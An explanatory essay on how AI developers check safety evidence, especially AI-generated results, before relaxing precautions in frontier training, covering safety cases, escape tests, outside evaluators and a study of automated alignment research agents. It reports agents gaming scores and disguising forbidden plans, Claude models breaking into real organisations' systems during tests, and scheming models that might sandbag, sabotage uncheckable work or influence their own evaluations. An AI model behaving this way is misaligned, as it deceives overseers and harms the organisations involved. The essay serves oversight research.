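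OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

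Bu (2026), in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review should work:

1. The training team writes the safety case, covering how it trains, contains and monitors the model.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run.
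4. Internal oversight bodies can examine the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it.
5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI pauses the affected runs.

The dissenting report helps counter wishful thinking because its writer has to look for reasons not to proceed. But a report on every run doesn't replace closer reading of particular results. OpenAI also wants AI agents to find and repair faulty training tasks, so some evidence in a safety case may depend on AI work. The guidelines don't appear to set a separate standard for that evidence.

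In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that it now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its isolated computing environments. A successful escape is easy to check because staff can reproduce it, and they can then repair the weakness. A failed attempt is much harder to check, since the environment may be secure, or the models may have missed a weakness or concealed it. Results that support relaxing a precaution are often harder to check than results that support adding one, because they often depend on a failure to find something rather than on a demonstration.

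Outside evaluators can find problems that internal checks miss. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October after adding safeguards. Three weeks later, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will test reassuring claims, such as the claim that training did not reward models for undermining their developer. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

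Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to place the burden of proof more clearly on relaxing precautions. In May 2025, the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed stricter protections, but it applied them because it could no longer rule out the need. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around plans for future safeguards and regular risk reports. Time magazine reported that the company had also dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

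Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, also from February 2026, discloses that staff working under time pressure used the model to debug the software for its own safety evaluations, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tools that measure it. The disclosure helps outsiders judge the safety evidence, but it doesn't require anyone to read AI-assisted results more closely.

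The same card contains an example of how a developer's hopes might affect its checks. Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them ultimately thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had first given answers suggesting it could, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view. Asking all 16 the same follow-up questions would have been a fairer test.

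A later incident shows that reassuring audits can be wrong. After Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

No AI developer appears to have published a rule requiring closer human reading of AI-generated results that would relax a precaution. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions for halting development and plans for outside oversight, but these are different commitments. The closest published rule may be in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which says OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the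 risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. These checks apply when a rival's release prompts the relaxation, not when AI-generated results do. Developers may have stricter unpublished rules.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The study by Chen and colleagues, published in August 2026, shows how a developer might check AI-generated safety research. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users who are wrong). Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to find ways for weak models to supervise stronger ones, in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

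Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods and trained a small model for about 30 minutes at a time. Software scored each method on three to five public benchmarks. On a benchmark where a perfect score is 1, the share of the gap that a method closed was

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. This discouraged agents from improving on one benchmark while ignoring the others.

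Chen and colleagues used several further checks:

- Before each run, a monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
- The agent described its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and couldn't change the description afterwards.
- The researchers tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.
- They tried selected methods on larger models and in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations.

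The top-scoring method improved results on the unseen benchmark for all ten problems. The selected methods also did better than the untrained model in almost every Petri comparison. Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. The agents also outperformed 28 experienced researchers, but that comparison favours the agents because they could learn from about 150 attempts, while each human proposal got no revisions.

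The cheating checks are less independent than the performance checks because Opus 4.8 wrote the methods, approved the code before each run and reviewed suspected cheating afterwards. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents had imitated the benchmarks or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. The true rate could be higher if Opus 4.8 overlooks the same problems as a reviewer that it does as an agent. People could test this by reading a random sample of the other 1,562 runs.

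The rule for detecting lost abilities was also lenient. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a capability test was entirely below the original model's. If the original model answered 70% of 400 questions correctly, a trained model that answered 61% correctly would still pass, because the intervals overlap. A non-inferiority test would instead require evidence that the loss was smaller than a chosen margin.

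In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its usual alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released version of Opus 4.8 reached 72%.

How closely people need to read this result depends on what they plan to do with it. A developer that adds the 2,400 examples to its usual training mainly needs to check for side effects, but one that replaces its usual training with them is relaxing a precaution and needs much stronger evidence. The new version still had 35% of the gap left, compared with 28% for the released model, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit used to measure its success. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks. They don't propose replacing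 the usual training, but a summary that mentioned only the two scores could make that look reasonable.

### Safety research that is harder to check

Chen and colleagues chose problems with measurable answers and warn that their findings may not apply to harder ones. Carlsmith explains why the difference matters. Some research only has to improve a number, and experiments or mathematical proofs can test much of the rest. But people can judge what he calls *conceptual research* only by thinking about it, and he considers humanity's record of reaching agreement on such questions much weaker than on questions that can be tested.

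A recommendation to relax a safeguard often combines all of these. For the slow safety test, software can recount how many failures each test caught, and an experiment can compare the tests on planted failures. But the developer must also judge whether future models will fail in similar ways. An agent could get every count right and still be wrong about future models, so readers should spend most of their time on that assumption.

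Readers can also examine how an AI produced the result. Carlsmith suggests studying how a system behaves on tasks that people can check, then using this to predict its reliability on tasks they can't. A developer could give its agents old cases in which it already knows whether removing a safeguard was safe, and count how often the agents wrongly recommend removal. This works less well if a model is scheming, because it might answer the checkable cases honestly and sabotage the others. A scheming model could also withhold its best work, even if people can recognise good research.

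Carlsmith is still optimistic about automating research that experiments can test, and wants to use this automated research to improve ways of evaluating research that they can't. For example, agents could plant subtle errors in arguments for removing safeguards, and the developer could measure how many its reviewers find. That would show whether closer reading catches enough errors to be relied on.
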